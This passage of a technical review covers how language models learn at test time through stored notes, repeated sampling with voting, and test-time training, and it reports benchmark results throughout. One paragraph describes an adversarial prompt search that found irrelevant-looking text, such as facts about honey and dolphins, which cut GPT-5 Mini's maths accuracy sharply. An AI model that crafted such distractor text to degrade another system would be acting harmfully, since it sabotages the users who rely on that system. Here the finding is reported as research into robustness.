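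The effect therefore seems to depend on how much the problems have in common. The gains are very large on a series of nearly identical puzzles with one reusable method, but small or absent on a mixed set of exam questions. Selecting what to keep also matters. When the software pasted in every earlier question and answer, GPT-4o scored 13.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 20% with a plain prompt.

### Edits instead of rewrites

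The curator has to write out the whole memory at every step, and it can lose parts of long notes. Suzgun and colleagues found cases where the model wrote "Previous content [...] preserved" instead of the content itself. In *Agentic Context Engineering*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) ran Dynamic Cheatsheet on AppWorld, a benchmark in which an agent (a model that acts through tools over many steps) writes code to operate everyday apps such as email. After 60 steps the memory held 18,282 tokens and accuracy was 66.7%. At the next step the model compressed the memory to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% that the agent reached with no memory. They call this context collapse.

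The paper's own method, ACE, replaces the single text with a "playbook" of bullets, each with an identifier and counts of how often it has helped or misled the model. A Generator attempts the task and marks which bullets were useful or harmful, a Reflector extracts lessons from the attempt, and a Curator turns these into a few new bullets. The same model fills all three roles. Ordinary code then adds the new bullets to the playbook and removes near-duplicates. In the accounts office, "this firm writes dates day-first" would be one bullet, and a new lesson about another supplier's tax codes could not overwrite it.

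Making small edits to the playbook instead of rewriting it in full accounts for most of ACE's advantage on AppWorld. With DeepSeek-V3.1, the average score on the normal test tasks was 53.3% without a playbook, 56.9% with full rewrites and 70.3% with small edits. Across both normal and harder tasks, the plain agent averaged 42.4%, Dynamic Cheatsheet 51.9% and ACE 59.5%. ACE started with a playbook built on training tasks, but without it ACE still scored 56.1%, higher than Dynamic Cheatsheet. ACE also helped the newer GPT-5.1, raising its score on the normal tasks from 54.2% to 65.8%.

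An alternative to editing notes is to test each new version before keeping it. *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) does this for the instructions in a prompt. The method needs a set of example tasks and a way to score answers. It runs the current prompt on a small batch of these tasks. A model then reads the full record, including feedback such as error messages, and proposes a revised prompt. GEPA keeps the revision only if it scores higher than the current prompt on the same batch, and then scores it on a validation set. After many rounds, it returns the prompt with the highest average score on that set.

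A search that always improves the current best prompt tends to get stuck, so GEPA keeps every prompt that achieves the best score on at least one validation task, unless another prompt dominates it. It picks one at random for the next round, favouring prompts that lead on more tasks. On four benchmarks with the small model Qwen3-8B, GEPA raised the average score by 12.4 points with this rule and by 6.1 points when it always chose the best prompt.

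Across six benchmarks, GEPA raised Qwen3-8B's average score from 45.2% to 54.9%. Reinforcement learning that changed the model's weights reached 48.9%, using 24,000 attempts at each benchmark's tasks compared with an average of about 3,900 for GEPA. Reinforcement learning did better on AIME 2025, scoring 38% to GEPA's 32%. The prompts GEPA wrote for Qwen3-8B also improved GPT-4.1 Mini by 9 points without any changes, compared with 12.2 points for prompts it wrote for GPT-4.1 Mini itself. GEPA keeps the weights fixed, but it is closer to training than Dynamic Cheatsheet is because it learns from labelled examples before deployment and then stops.

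Agrawal and colleagues, who developed GEPA, count short prompts as an advantage, while Zhang and colleagues, who developed ACE, argue that shortening discards details that agents need. In Zhang and colleagues' own tests, ACE scored 59.4% on AppWorld and GEPA 46.4%, and on a medical diagnosis benchmark ACE scored 90.2% and GEPA 76.4%. They also grant that short instructions often suit HotpotQA, where answers require facts from several documents, and this is one of the benchmarks on which GEPA did best. The disagreement probably reflects differences between tasks more than between methods. *Meta Context Engineering via Agentic Skill Evolution* (2026) describes a system that revises its own note-keeping procedure as well as its notes, and the resulting contexts ranged from 1,500 to 86,000 tokens depending on the task. The paper reports higher training accuracy than ACE with 4.8 times fewer attempts.

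### Learning without an answer key

A system in ordinary use rarely finds out whether its answer was correct, so ReasoningBank (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) uses a second model call after each task to judge from the record whether the attempt succeeded. The system then draws lessons from the attempt, either strategies to repeat after a success or mistakes to avoid after a failure. Each lesson has a title, a one-sentence description and a short explanation. For a new task, the software adds the most relevant lessons to the agent's instructions.

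On WebArena, where agents complete tasks on working copies of websites, Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded on 40.5% of tasks without memory and 48.8% with ReasoningBank. Claude 3.7 Sonnet went from 41.7% to 46.3%. On SWE-Bench-Verified, which asks for fixes to real software bugs, Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 54.0% to 57.4%. On the shopping websites, ReasoningBank reached 46.5% with lessons from successes alone and 49.7% with lessons from failures added. AWM, an older method that stores reusable routines, fell from 44.4% to 42.2% when it also used failures. Failed attempts seem to help only after the system has worked out what went wrong.

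ReasoningBank also combines notes with extra sampling. The agent tries the same task several times, and a model compares the attempts to identify which steps worked. On the shopping tasks, choosing the best of five attempts improved the score from 39.0% to 42.2% without memory, and from 49.7% to 55.1% with ReasoningBank. The extra attempts also improved the notes. A single randomly chosen attempt succeeded 53.0% of the time when the notes came from five attempts per task, compared with 49.7% when they came from one.

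Zheng and colleagues replace the judge with agreement among the model's own answers. Their system, TF-TTCL, answers a question once in the most probable way, then rewrites the question in four different styles and answers each version. The most common answer counts as good and the others as bad. If all five differ, the system learns nothing from the question. Otherwise, it picks the most confident answer from each group, and the model writes one rule about what to do and one about what to avoid. For a word problem about Henry and three friends sharing pizzas, for example, the rules are to count everyone, including Henry, and not to divide by three. For each new question, the system retrieves up to 30 rules of each type.

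Llama-3.1-8B's average over four mathematics benchmarks rose from 39.0% to 44.9%. DeepSeek-V3.2 rose from 66.7% to 83.3% on AIME 2024, which is five more questions out of 30. On GSM8k, a set of school word problems, most of the improvement does not seem to depend on relevant lessons from earlier problems. The plain model scored 82.49% and the full system scored 87.49%, but the system still scored 87.41%, one question fewer, with rules chosen at random. Without the step that sorts good answers from bad ones, it scored 85.97%. Relevance mattered more on financial questions with free-form answers, where choosing rules at random removed about a third of the improvement.

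EvoLib, which Xu, Sordoni and colleagues (2026) describe in *Test-Time Learning with an Evolving Library*, keeps score of whether each note is helping. Its library contains skills, such as a function from a working program, and insights, such as a warning about a common mistake. For each problem the model makes several attempts with different entries in its context and then grades them, for instance by running the code on tests that it has written itself. An entry earns credit

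credit = log(average grade with the entry) − log(average grade without it)

Suppose attempts with a note in the context score 0.6 on average and those without it score 0.4. The note's credit for that problem is log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. If the averages are reversed on the next problem, the credit is −0.41 and the note's mean credit drops to zero. Skills can get additional credit when the attempts that produced them score above average. Entries with more credit are more likely to appear in later prompts, so outdated ones appear less often without anybody deleting them. A model call also merges similar entries into more general ones.

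Xu and colleagues gave each method the same token budget and averaged three runs. With o4-mini on recent Harvard-MIT Mathematics Tournament problems, the plain model scored 57.0%, Dynamic Cheatsheet 66.7% and EvoLib 77.4%. With GPT-4o on the hard problems of BigCodeBench, a programming benchmark, the same three methods scored 29.7%, 35.8% and 40.8%. But EvoLib goes over the same problems several times in these experiments and keeps the best answer to each, so part of the improvement comes from retrying. Drawing many answers and keeping the one with the highest grade scored 74.2% and 37.2%, better than Dynamic Cheatsheet on both benchmarks.

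Tests on streams of tasks, with one attempt at each, are cleaner evidence of learning. On a set of planning problems, o4-mini succeeded 62.8% of the time unaided, 65.0% with Dynamic Cheatsheet and 72.8% with EvoLib. ReasoningBank made no difference, and pasting past attempts into the prompt without distilling them cut success to 39.4%. On ScienceWorld, which simulates simple science experiments, EvoLib beat the plain model by only 4.1 points.

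### How errors get into the notes

A note affects every later task that uses it, so a wrong note can do more damage than a wrong answer. On the invoice, the model's most probable reading of 03/04 is 4 March, which is wrong. If that reading still has an 80% probability when the question is rewritten, at least two of the four other answers will agree with it about 97% of the time. TF-TTCL would then record 4 March as the good answer and write a rule in favour of reading the month first. Voting among answers would also get this invoice wrong, but it would not store a rule that could mislead the model on the next one.

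Zhang and colleagues found this sort of damage on FiNER, a benchmark that requires labeling items in financial filings with one of 139 types. DeepSeek-V3.1 scored 70.7% without notes. ACE raised this to 76.7% when correct answers were available after each question. Without those answers, ACE scored 67.3% and Dynamic Cheatsheet 68.3%. ACE worked without correct answers on AppWorld because the agent runs code, so crashes and error messages can reveal mistakes, whereas a plausible but wrong label in a filing produces no error. The problem depends partly on the model, since ACE without correct answers raised GPT-5.1's FiNER score from 73.5% to 75.2%.

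Occasional errors seem to matter less. When Zhang and colleagues inserted harmful reflections at every fifth step, ACE's accuracy on FiNER fell only from 78.3% to 76.1%, and it dropped below the plain model's only when they did so at every step. In these runs, however, the remaining reflections had access to correct answers. ReasoningBank's judge was right 72.7% of the time, and Ouyang and colleagues found similar success rates when they randomly flipped correct labels to simulate judges with 70% to 90% accuracy. These tests probably make memory look sturdier than it is, because random errors tend to cancel out over many tasks, whereas a model that misreads a date format will misjudge every such invoice in the same direction. EvoLib averages its credits over many problems, which helps with random errors but not with a consistent bias. Xu and colleagues say that it works best where checking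 a solution is easier than producing one.

Weak models also write poor notes. On AIME 2024, GPT-4o-mini scored 20.0% with an empty memory and 13.3% with a curated one. Suzgun and colleagues explain that it produced too few correct solutions to store and made poor use of those it had. Claude 3.5 Haiku, also a small model, improved from 26.7% to 36.7% on the same test, so size alone doesn't explain the result. Suzgun and colleagues also found little benefit for the reasoning models DeepSeek R1 and o1, whose solutions were very long. Dynamic Cheatsheet did help o4-mini in Xu and colleagues' tests, so it can help some reasoning models.

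Even accurate notes can hurt performance on a task they don't suit. In *Beyond Experience Retrieval*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that software usually retrieves notes because they resemble the new problem, but a similar note won't necessarily help solve it. They instead train a small model (0.6 billion parameters) to write advice for a larger frozen one, and reward the small model when the larger one answers correctly. This method does update weights, but only those of the small model.

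Harmless-looking text in a prompt can sharply lower a model's accuracy. Agrawal and colleagues ran GEPA in reverse to find additions to a prompt that would lower GPT-5 Mini's score on AIME 2025 without contradicting the task. A few facts about honey, the Nile and sleeping dolphins, mixed in with the formatting instructions, cut accuracy from 76% to 10%. Most answers ended with the literal placeholder for the final answer instead of a number. A search for the worst text will find worse text than a note-keeping system produces by accident, but irrelevant notes can clearly reduce accuracy.

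### Which failures stored lessons repair

A higher score does not show what the notes changed. *FINDER* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) examined this for deep-research agents, which answer obscure questions by searching a large document collection over many steps. The study used BrowseComp-Plus, which gives every system the same collection. Each method could learn from 100 questions with known answers, then kept its notes fixed for 630 new questions. A language model then sorted every wrong answer by its main cause and every stored note by the type of failure it addressed.

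The unaided agent using Qwen3.6-35B-A3B failed 311 of the 630 questions because it searched poorly, and another 89 because it handled the process badly, for instance by not stopping to answer. ACE's notes matched these failures fairly well, since 61 of its 124 entries were about searching, but search failures rose slightly, to 318. HiExp, which builds advice by contrasting successful and failed attempts, had a similar share of notes about searching and reduced search failures to 284. Notes can therefore address the right problem without changing the agent's behaviour.

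In other cases the notes reduced one kind of failure but increased another. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, ACE cut process failures from 96 to 46, but failures to base the answer on the evidence rose from 7 to 37. HiExp showed the same shift. Perhaps the agents learned to answer sooner, with less evidence, though the study does not test this explanation.

One pair of notes suggests that advice about searching often fails because the agent can't carry it out. A training question asked for the independence date of a country whose former head of state shares a first name with a Disney character. ACE stored the advice to list all past leaders of the candidate countries and look for a matching name. That makes sense with a database, but the agent had only a text search box. FINDER, Li and colleagues' method, stored advice to search for the rarest clue on its own and add the others later, along with queries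 it had tried on the actual search engine. Its example query, "Vanuatu official language Bislama", is an odd choice because it names the country that the question withholds, but the agent can at least follow the advice.

FINDER learns only from questions that the agent sometimes gets right and sometimes gets wrong. It compares each failed attempt with the most efficient successful one, finds where they diverge and writes a lesson for that stage. The stages are finding sources, verifying them and deciding when to answer. Before writing a lesson for either of the first two, it tests new queries on the search engine. An editor then adds, merges or deletes playbook entries within a fixed budget. The finished playbooks had 11 to 19 entries, compared with 116 to 319 for ACE. The table shows the percentage of the 630 questions that each agent answered correctly.

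| Model | No notes | ACE | HiExp | FINDER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 51.0 | 53.4 | 53.2 | 60.3 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 33.3 | 36.0 | 35.2 | 39.4 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 26.4 | 28.0 | 31.4 | 45.6 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 40.5 | 39.4 | 39.7 | 44.1 |

On Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, FINDER's notes corrected 140 wrong answers and made 19 right answers wrong, while ACE's corrected 67 and made 57 wrong. Some of these changes are due to chance, because the agents sample their actions and each configuration ran only once. A second run without notes would also have corrected some answers and made others wrong. ACE's small net improvement is therefore hard to distinguish from noise, but chance is unlikely to explain FINDER's. On the 140 corrected questions, the agent searched about as often as it had without notes but repeated 7.5 fewer queries per question. It also no longer ran out of its search allowance,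 which had happened on 17% of them. These changes in habits fit the view that much of what such an agent can learn from notes is how its own tools behave.

The notes helped much less with failures to use evidence properly. These failures were the second most common cause of wrong answers on GPT-OSS-120B, with 122 cases. With ACE's notes, which addressed this failure more than any other, the count rose to 147. FINDER devoted three of its eight decision rules for this model to the same failure, and the count fell by only about seven.

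## What does drawing more answers achieve, and is it learning?

In Xu and colleagues' tests, drawing many answers to each question and keeping the best one outperformed Dynamic Cheatsheet. Extra computation on a single question can therefore improve answers as much as stored notes do, though in a different way.

### How the methods work

The software usually picks each next token at random, according to the probabilities the model assigns. A different pick early on can change the rest of the solution, so the same model can give several answers to the same question. The weights and the prompt determine how often each answer comes up. Each attempt is drawn independently from this fixed distribution, so later attempts don't benefit from earlier ones.

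The system then has to return one of the answers. Majority voting, also called self-consistency, returns the most common one. Best-of-N scores all N attempts and returns the highest-scoring one. The scorer may be a program, such as a set of tests for code, or another model that judges solutions. Search also scores unfinished solutions. It generates several possible next steps, drops the ones that look weak and continues from the rest.

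Test-time scaling can also make a single attempt longer. The model writes out a chain of reasoning before it answers, and since each token joins the context, it can build on earlier steps or correct them. Reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 are trained with reinforcement learning to do this without being prompted. Zhang, Lyu and colleagues call this internal scaling in *A Survey on Test-Time Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025). The training happens before release, and the weights stay fixed while the model reasons.

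*Large Language Monkeys* (2024), by Bradley Brown and colleagues, measured how coverage, the share of questions with at least one correct answer among the samples, grows with the number of samples. Snell and colleagues (2024) studied how to divide a fixed amount of computation, and found that varying the amount by question difficulty can work better than using the same amount for every question.

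### The chance of at least one correct answer

Suppose that each attempt is correct with probability p, and that a perfect checker recognises a correct answer when it sees one. All N attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^N, so the chance of success is

1 − (1 − p)^N

If a model has a 30% chance of answering a question correctly, the chance that at least one of 10 independent answers is correct is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%. Drawing more answers doesn't change the model's weights or its notes.

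The number of attempts needed rises quickly as p, the chance that a single attempt is correct, falls. A 95% chance of at least one correct answer takes 9 attempts when p is 0.3, about 300 when p is 0.01 and about 3,000 when p is 0.001. If p is 0, more attempts don't help.

A benchmark contains questions of all these kinds, so its average accuracy poorly predicts what sampling will achieve. If p is 0.6 on half the questions and 0 on the other half, average accuracy is 30%, as in the example above, but ten attempts reach about 50% coverage instead of 97%, and further attempts add almost nothing. Bay and Yearick (2026) proved in *When More Sampling Hurts* that putting the average into the formula always overstates coverage when difficulty varies between questions. The variation also explains why coverage tends to climb slowly. Easy questions are solved within a few attempts, and then each further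 question often needs exponentially more computation (*Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling*, 2026).

The largest recent measurements show the same pattern. Hariri, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs*, collected 80 answers to each of 120 competition mathematics questions from 20 configurations of openly available models. Median coverage rose from 56% with one answer to 82% with 80. They also put 3,600 graduate-level questions to gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, with its reasoning effort set to high. On 650 of them, all 80 answers were wrong. These are multiple-choice questions with up to ten options, and picking at random would almost certainly have found the right one at least once in 80 tries, so the model must have been consistently biased toward wrong answers.

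### Choosing which answer to return

Perfect checkers are rare outside areas such as formal proof. Without one, the system has to choose among its answers, and voting works well only if the correct answer is more common than any single wrong one. Suppose again that p = 0.3. In the first case, one wrong answer has a probability of 0.5, and the remaining attempts each give a different wrong answer. In the second case, seven wrong answers each have a probability of 0.1. If answers tie for the most votes, the system picks one of them at random.

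| Samples | At least one correct | Vote correct, one wrong answer at 0.5 | Vote correct, seven wrong answers at 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 10 | 97% | 24% | 57% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | about 1% | over 99% |

As the number of samples N grows, the share of votes for each answer approaches its probability, so the vote settles on the model's most probable answer. If that answer is wrong, drawing more samples makes the correct answer more likely to appear among them but less likely to win the vote. Bay and Yearick prove this in general. Yu, Tan and colleagues (2025) prove the same result in *Extending Test-Time Scaling*, after encountering an example when they gave Gemini 2.5 Pro problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. On problem 3, the model gave the incorrect answer "2" more often than the correct "4", and voting accuracy fell steadily as the number of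 samples rose to 30.

Sampling can produce a correct answer to many more questions than voting gets right. Bay and Yearick analysed 256 answers to each of 500 mathematics questions from Llama-3.2-1B, a very small model. A single answer was right about 27% of the time. Voting reached 45% and levelled off at around 64 samples, although at least one sampled answer was correct for 88% of the questions. On more than half of the questions that voting got right, most of the model's answers were wrong, but the errors were so scattered that the correct answer was still the most common, as in the last column of the table. For stronger models the gap is smaller, but it doesn't disappear. *Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling* (2026), which calls voting a "mode amplifier", found that a correct answer was sampled but lost the vote on 6.6% of problems.

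Voting can also raise average accuracy while making a correct answer less likely on most questions. Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, compared one sample with a vote over 64 on the science questions of GPQA Diamond. The vote lowered the chance of a correct answer on 56.6% of questions for Qwen2.5-7B and 65.7% for Llama-3-8B, yet average accuracy rose from 34.2% to 36.9% and from 27.3% to 31.3%, respectively. This happened because the gains were larger than the losses. If the right answer comes up 20% of the time and a wrong one is more common, voting can lower the chance of a correct answer by at most 20 points. If the right answer is the most common at 40%, voting can raise that chance by up to 60 points.

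Knowing in advance which questions to vote on would help. Bahuguna tried using agreement among the first few answers, and then the model's uncertainty about each token, but neither did noticeably better than always voting. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026) recommends counting the wrong answers a system corrects when it overrules the vote separately from the right answers it spoils, because a method that does a lot of both can look harmless on average. Confidence seems more useful for saving computation. Yang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling with Confidence*, first trained a model to state its confidence more accurately, then stopped sampling once one answer was clearly ahead. This matched or beat voting while using up to 12 times fewer samples.

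Replacing the vote with a scorer moves the problem into the scorer. With more candidates, there is a greater chance that one of them gets a high score it doesn't deserve, and best-of-N picks exactly that one. The strongest single-answer model in the 20-configuration comparison by Hariri and colleagues shows how much the choice of selector matters:

| Method, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking on 120 questions | Correct |
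|---|---|
| One answer | 75.6% |
| Vote over 80 answers | 78.3% |
| The answer out of 80 with the highest average token probability | 65.8% |
| At least one correct among the 80 | 91.7% |

Choosing the answer whose tokens had the highest probability under the model was worse than not sampling at all. A dedicated judging model did better. On 186 newer competition problems, it scored every attempt without access to the correct answer, and the system's accuracy was 8 to 16 percentage points lower than if it had always chosen a correct attempt when there was one.

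Voting also needs answers that differ in a way software can count. Ahmed and Elafifi (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling for Open-Ended Reasoning at Small Model Scale*, grouped free-form answers by meaning and returned the most typical member of the largest group. Across three models with 2 to 3 billion parameters, voting added 10 to 29 points on a small set of mathematics problems but at most 0.3 points on a ten-point quality scale for open-ended questions. Almost all of the 64 answers to a typical open-ended question meant the same thing. More random sampling made the answers more varied but worse.

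### Voting on every step of a long task

An agent working through a website makes a dozen or more decisions per task, and each changes what it can do next. In *Agentic Test-Time Scaling for WebAgents*, Lee, Erdogan and colleagues (2026) sampled several candidate actions from gpt-oss-120b at every step and carried out the most common one. The table shows the share of tasks that succeeded and, for the longer benchmark, the tokens used per task.

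| Candidates per step | WebArena-Lite | Online-Mind2Web | Tokens, Online-Mind2Web |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38.8% | 22.6% | 169,000 |
| 5 | 42.4% | 20.2% | 888,000 |
| 10 | 43.2% | 17.9% | 1.7 million |
| 20 | 43.0% | 15.1% | 3.6 million |

On WebArena-Lite, drawing more than about ten candidates brought no further benefit. On Online-Mind2Web, where tasks averaged 17 steps, success fell with every increase in computation, and a twentyfold increase cut it by a third. Each setting was run only once there, so the exact figures are uncertain. Lee and colleagues suggest that votes split among differently worded versions of the same action, although they already used a model to merge such duplicates.

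Better selection helped more than extra candidates. With five candidates, another call to the same model to choose among them raised success on Online-Mind2Web from 20.2% to 27.4%. This helped most when the candidates disagreed. When they agreed, the extra call sometimes overturned a correct choice, so Lee and colleagues recommend making it only when the vote is close.

### When longer reasoning helps and when it hurts

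Reasoning at length changes a model's distribution of answers, which drawing more samples cannot do. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) isolated this effect with Qwen3 models, which can run with or without a chain of reasoning on identical weights. With reasoning on, the share of questions that a model got wrong more often than right fell from 37% to 14%, averaged over five benchmarks and two model sizes. But the remaining errors were more alike. On one mathematics benchmark, two wrong answers to the same question matched 51% of the time with reasoning and 38% without it, and reasoning increased the match rate in all ten comparisons. Agreement among a reasoning model's answers is therefore weaker evidence that they are right. The two effects roughly cancelled out for voting, which corrected about a quarter of the remaining errors on the main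 mathematics benchmark with or without reasoning.

Longer reasoning also has diminishing returns. When Yu and colleagues raised the limit on Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning from 1,000 to 32,000 tokens on three Olympiad problems, accuracy rose early and then levelled off.

*Understanding the Role of Training Data in Test-Time Scaling* (Javanmard, Mirzasoleiman and Mirrokni, 2025) proves that, in a simplified setting, extra reasoning steps can make an answer worse when training did not cover the skills the task needs. The model is a single linear attention layer, much like the one that fitted y = wx from examples, except that it outputs an estimate of w. At test time, it repeatedly adds its estimate to its context and produces a revised one. The number of rounds represents the length of a chain of reasoning.

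Each round works much like a gradient step. In the earlier example, with the points (1, 2) and (2, 4), a step size of 0.2 reached the correct value, 2, at once. But the step size comes from the layer's frozen weights, which suit the training data. If the x values in training were smaller, the layer might have learned a step size of 0.5. On the same two points, the estimate then goes

0 → 5 → −2.5 → 8.75

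Each round multiplies the error by 1 − 0.5 × (1² + 2²) = −1.5, so each round overshoots further than the last. The error is smallest with no rounds, when the layer outputs 0. Rounds reduce the error only when this factor is between −1 and 1.

In their full proof, Javanmard and colleagues use inputs with many dimensions and treat each direction in that space as a skill. A skill that is less than about half as strong in the training data as in the test data gets worse with each round, while well-covered skills keep improving. They saw the same pattern in a small transformer with 9.5 million parameters.

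Their evidence from an ordinary language model is weaker. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B to find polynomial roots and tested it on greatest common divisors, a skill that this training did not help. The fine-tuned model scored 1.4 points below the original among short answers and 6.4 points below among longer ones. But each model chose how long to reason, and the longer answers probably went with harder questions, so the comparison does not show that less reasoning would have helped on any given question.

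### Where the limit lies

Sampling finds what the model can already produce. A correct answer has to appear among the samples, which depends on the model's distribution, and the selector has to recognise it. A better selector can close the gap between 45% and 88% on the mathematics questions above, but it can't help with the 650 questions that had no correct answer in 80 samples. Those require a change to the distribution, through new information in the context, different weights or a stronger model.

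Entries to the AI Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for AI systems, show how much a stronger model helps. According to *Model Capability Dominates* (2026), the 2024 winner solved 29 of 50 problems by voting over 48 attempts. The 2025 winner solved 34 with 64 attempts and heavy custom training. In 2026, the paper's own entry solved 42 with eight attempts from an off-the-shelf model, and the top leaderboard score was 46. The problems change each year, so the scores are not strictly comparable, but the trend fits the formula, in which raising p makes a large N unnecessary.

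The answers a model can already produce include some that appear only once in a thousand tries, and these may be new to everyone. With a sound checker, repeated sampling can find such an answer dependably, so the system as a whole can solve a problem that it could not reliably solve before. But the model's chance of producing the answer in a single try stays the same, so there is no improvement that could carry over to a related question. The method works on new questions wherever a checker exists, and the sampling must be repeated in full each time.

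### Attempts that read earlier attempts

Everything so far assumed that attempts are independent. Many systems instead show the model its previous attempt, sometimes with feedback, and ask for a better one. The chance of success can then change from one attempt to the next, and the formula becomes

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p_N)

where p₂ depends on the first attempt, p₃ on the first two, and so on. Ten independent attempts at p = 0.05 succeed 40% of the time. If each failure teaches the model enough to raise p by another 0.05, ten attempts succeed 97% of the time. But if the first mistake anchors the model and p drops to 0.01 for the remaining nine attempts, the chance is only 13%.

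Revising earlier answers can solve fewer questions than making independent attempts. In *Learning to Reason from Feedback at Test-Time*, Li, Lyu and Wang (2025) gave two small models 32 attempts at mathematics and programming questions that they had failed at first. An automatic checker compared each answer with the correct one or ran the code, and the system kept any attempt that passed. For Llama-3.1-8B, independent attempts solved 66.7% of the questions on average. Revising the previous attempts solved 36.0%, and revising after the model had criticised its own work solved 44.5%. On school word problems, revision with self-criticism took 20 hours of computing time, compared with 3 hours for independent attempts. Li, Lyu and Wang attribute revision's poor results to long contexts, which these models handle badly.

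A stronger model did gain from its earlier attempts. Yu and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro write 15 programs for each of five problems from the 2025 International Olympiad in Informatics and averaged the total score over five trials.

| How the 15 programs came about | Who chose | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| 15 independent attempts | The model | 93 |
| Three rounds of five, each reading two programs from the round before | The model | 172 |
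| 15 independent attempts | The official scoring | 185 |
| Three rounds of five, each reading two programs from the round before | A human expert | 222 |

The first two rows are the most informative comparison because they use the same number of programs and the same judge. The score nearly doubled when the model read earlier programs. In the last row, three rounds with a human judge produced better programs than the best of 15 independent ones, so the model was no longer drawing from its original distribution. The size of the effect is uncertain because scores on individual problems varied a lot between trials and the set has only five problems.

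One can reasonably call this learning, since the earlier programs made the later ones better without any change to the weights. It works the same way as in-context learning, because the context now contains something the model did not have at the start. The case for calling it learning is strongest when the feedback comes from outside the model. If the accounts software rejects 4 March because it falls before the order date, the model receives a fact it could not have worked out by reasoning.

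The case against calling this learning depends on what counts as a later input. All the attempts address one question, so they can be seen as rough work within a single answer. A model also reads and corrects its own earlier steps during a long chain of reasoning. If revision counts as learning, it is hard to explain why correcting an arithmetic slip wouldn't count too, and the word would then cover most of what reasoning models do.

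Asawa and colleagues' measure of gain settles part of this dispute. One can treat each attempt as an input, and the gain is then the difference in score between a model that reads its earlier attempts and the same model making an equal number of independent ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored higher when it read its earlier attempts, while Llama-3.1-8B scored lower. It seems fair to call Gemini's improvement learning within a question, but test-time learning also requires something to carry over to the next question.

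By default, nothing from drawing more answers carries over to later problems, because the system discards the other attempts, their scores and any feedback once it returns its answer. *Consolidating Reasoning with Test-Time Training* (2026) points out that voting also ignores sound steps in attempts that reached a wrong answer, since it counts only final answers.

Drawing more answers has a lasting effect only if the system takes a further step. ReasoningBank, for example, writes a note after comparing several attempts, and TTRL uses the winning answer as a training signal. In Game of 24, a system that only samples would have to find GPT-4o's program again for every puzzle, whereas Dynamic Cheatsheet had to find it only once.

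## What changes when the model takes training steps at test time?

A training step at test time changes the model's weights, and so the probability of every answer. In principle, it can therefore help with a question that the model always gets wrong, where sampling more answers cannot. *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (Tandon, Dalal and colleagues, 2025) defines test-time training as any training that sets up its own learning problem for each test input, and traces the idea to statistical methods of the 1970s that fitted a new curve to the data points nearest each query. When training happens after the input arrives, the model only has to be good at that input, whereas an ordinary model has to be ready for every input it might receive, which limits how good it can be at any one of them.

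Test-time training uses the same kind of gradient steps as fine-tuning, but usually restores the original weights after the model answers. The correct answer isn't available at test time, so each method needs another training signal, and the choice of signal largely determines what the model learns.

### Practice tasks made from the examples

A prompt with worked examples already contains some correct answers. Akyürek, Damani and colleagues (2024), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning*, turn them into a training set by hiding one answer at a time. Suppose the accounts office has three corrected invoices, dated 25/03, 17/04 and 05/06, and the model must now read 03/04. The software hides the answer to 05/06, shows the model the other two invoices with their answers, and trains it to produce "5 June". Hiding each answer in turn gives three practice tasks,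 and swapping the order of the two visible examples makes six. With K examples, practice task j is

dⱼ = (all pairs (xₖ, yₖ) with k ≠ j, then xⱼ as the question and yⱼ as the answer)

Gradient steps on these tasks train a fresh LoRA. The model then reads 03/04 with all three examples still in its prompt, and the software deletes the LoRA afterwards. Each practice task has the same form as the real question, so the steps train the model to infer the rule from examples. Training on each pair separately would mostly teach it the answers to those pairs.

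Akyürek and colleagues tested this on the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of coloured-grid puzzles. Each puzzle shows two to seven pairs of grids, and the same hidden rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The solver has two attempts to apply the rule to a new grid. The rule still holds after rotation, reflection or a change of colours if every grid in the puzzle changes in the same way, so the software could add transformed copies of the practice tasks, up to 250 per puzzle. The model trained on the tasks in two passes. To answer, it solved several rotated and reflected versions of the puzzle, and the software undid the transformations and took a vote.

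The team had first fine-tuned the base models on artificial puzzles of the same kind. On 80 puzzles, a fine-tuned Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters scored 5% without the extra training steps and 29% with them, which is the "up to six times" improvement reported in the paper's abstract. (The paper also gives 29 as the number of puzzles solved, which would be 36%, but the gain is roughly sixfold either way.) The method solved 55% fewer puzzles without the transformed copies, 38% fewer when it trained on the pairs separately, and 24% fewer when all the puzzles shared one LoRA. On the full set of 400 puzzles, a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters went from 18.3% to 47.1%, though some of that gain may come from the voting. Applied to another team's model, the method reached 53.0%, and combined with a system that writes programs it reached about 62%, close to the human average of 60.2%. The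 same combination scored 47.5% on a hidden test set, which is probably the fairer measure because the team had tuned its settings on the 80 puzzles.

General-purpose reasoning models have since overtaken these results. OpenAI's o3 already scored 82.8% in the comparison that Akyürek and colleagues published. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, then released harder versions. On ARC-AGI-2, o3 scored only 3%, according to *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet and colleagues, May 2025). In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra reached 95.8%, according to ARC Prize results quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. The ARC experiments are still useful evidence of how much a small model can learn from a few examples.

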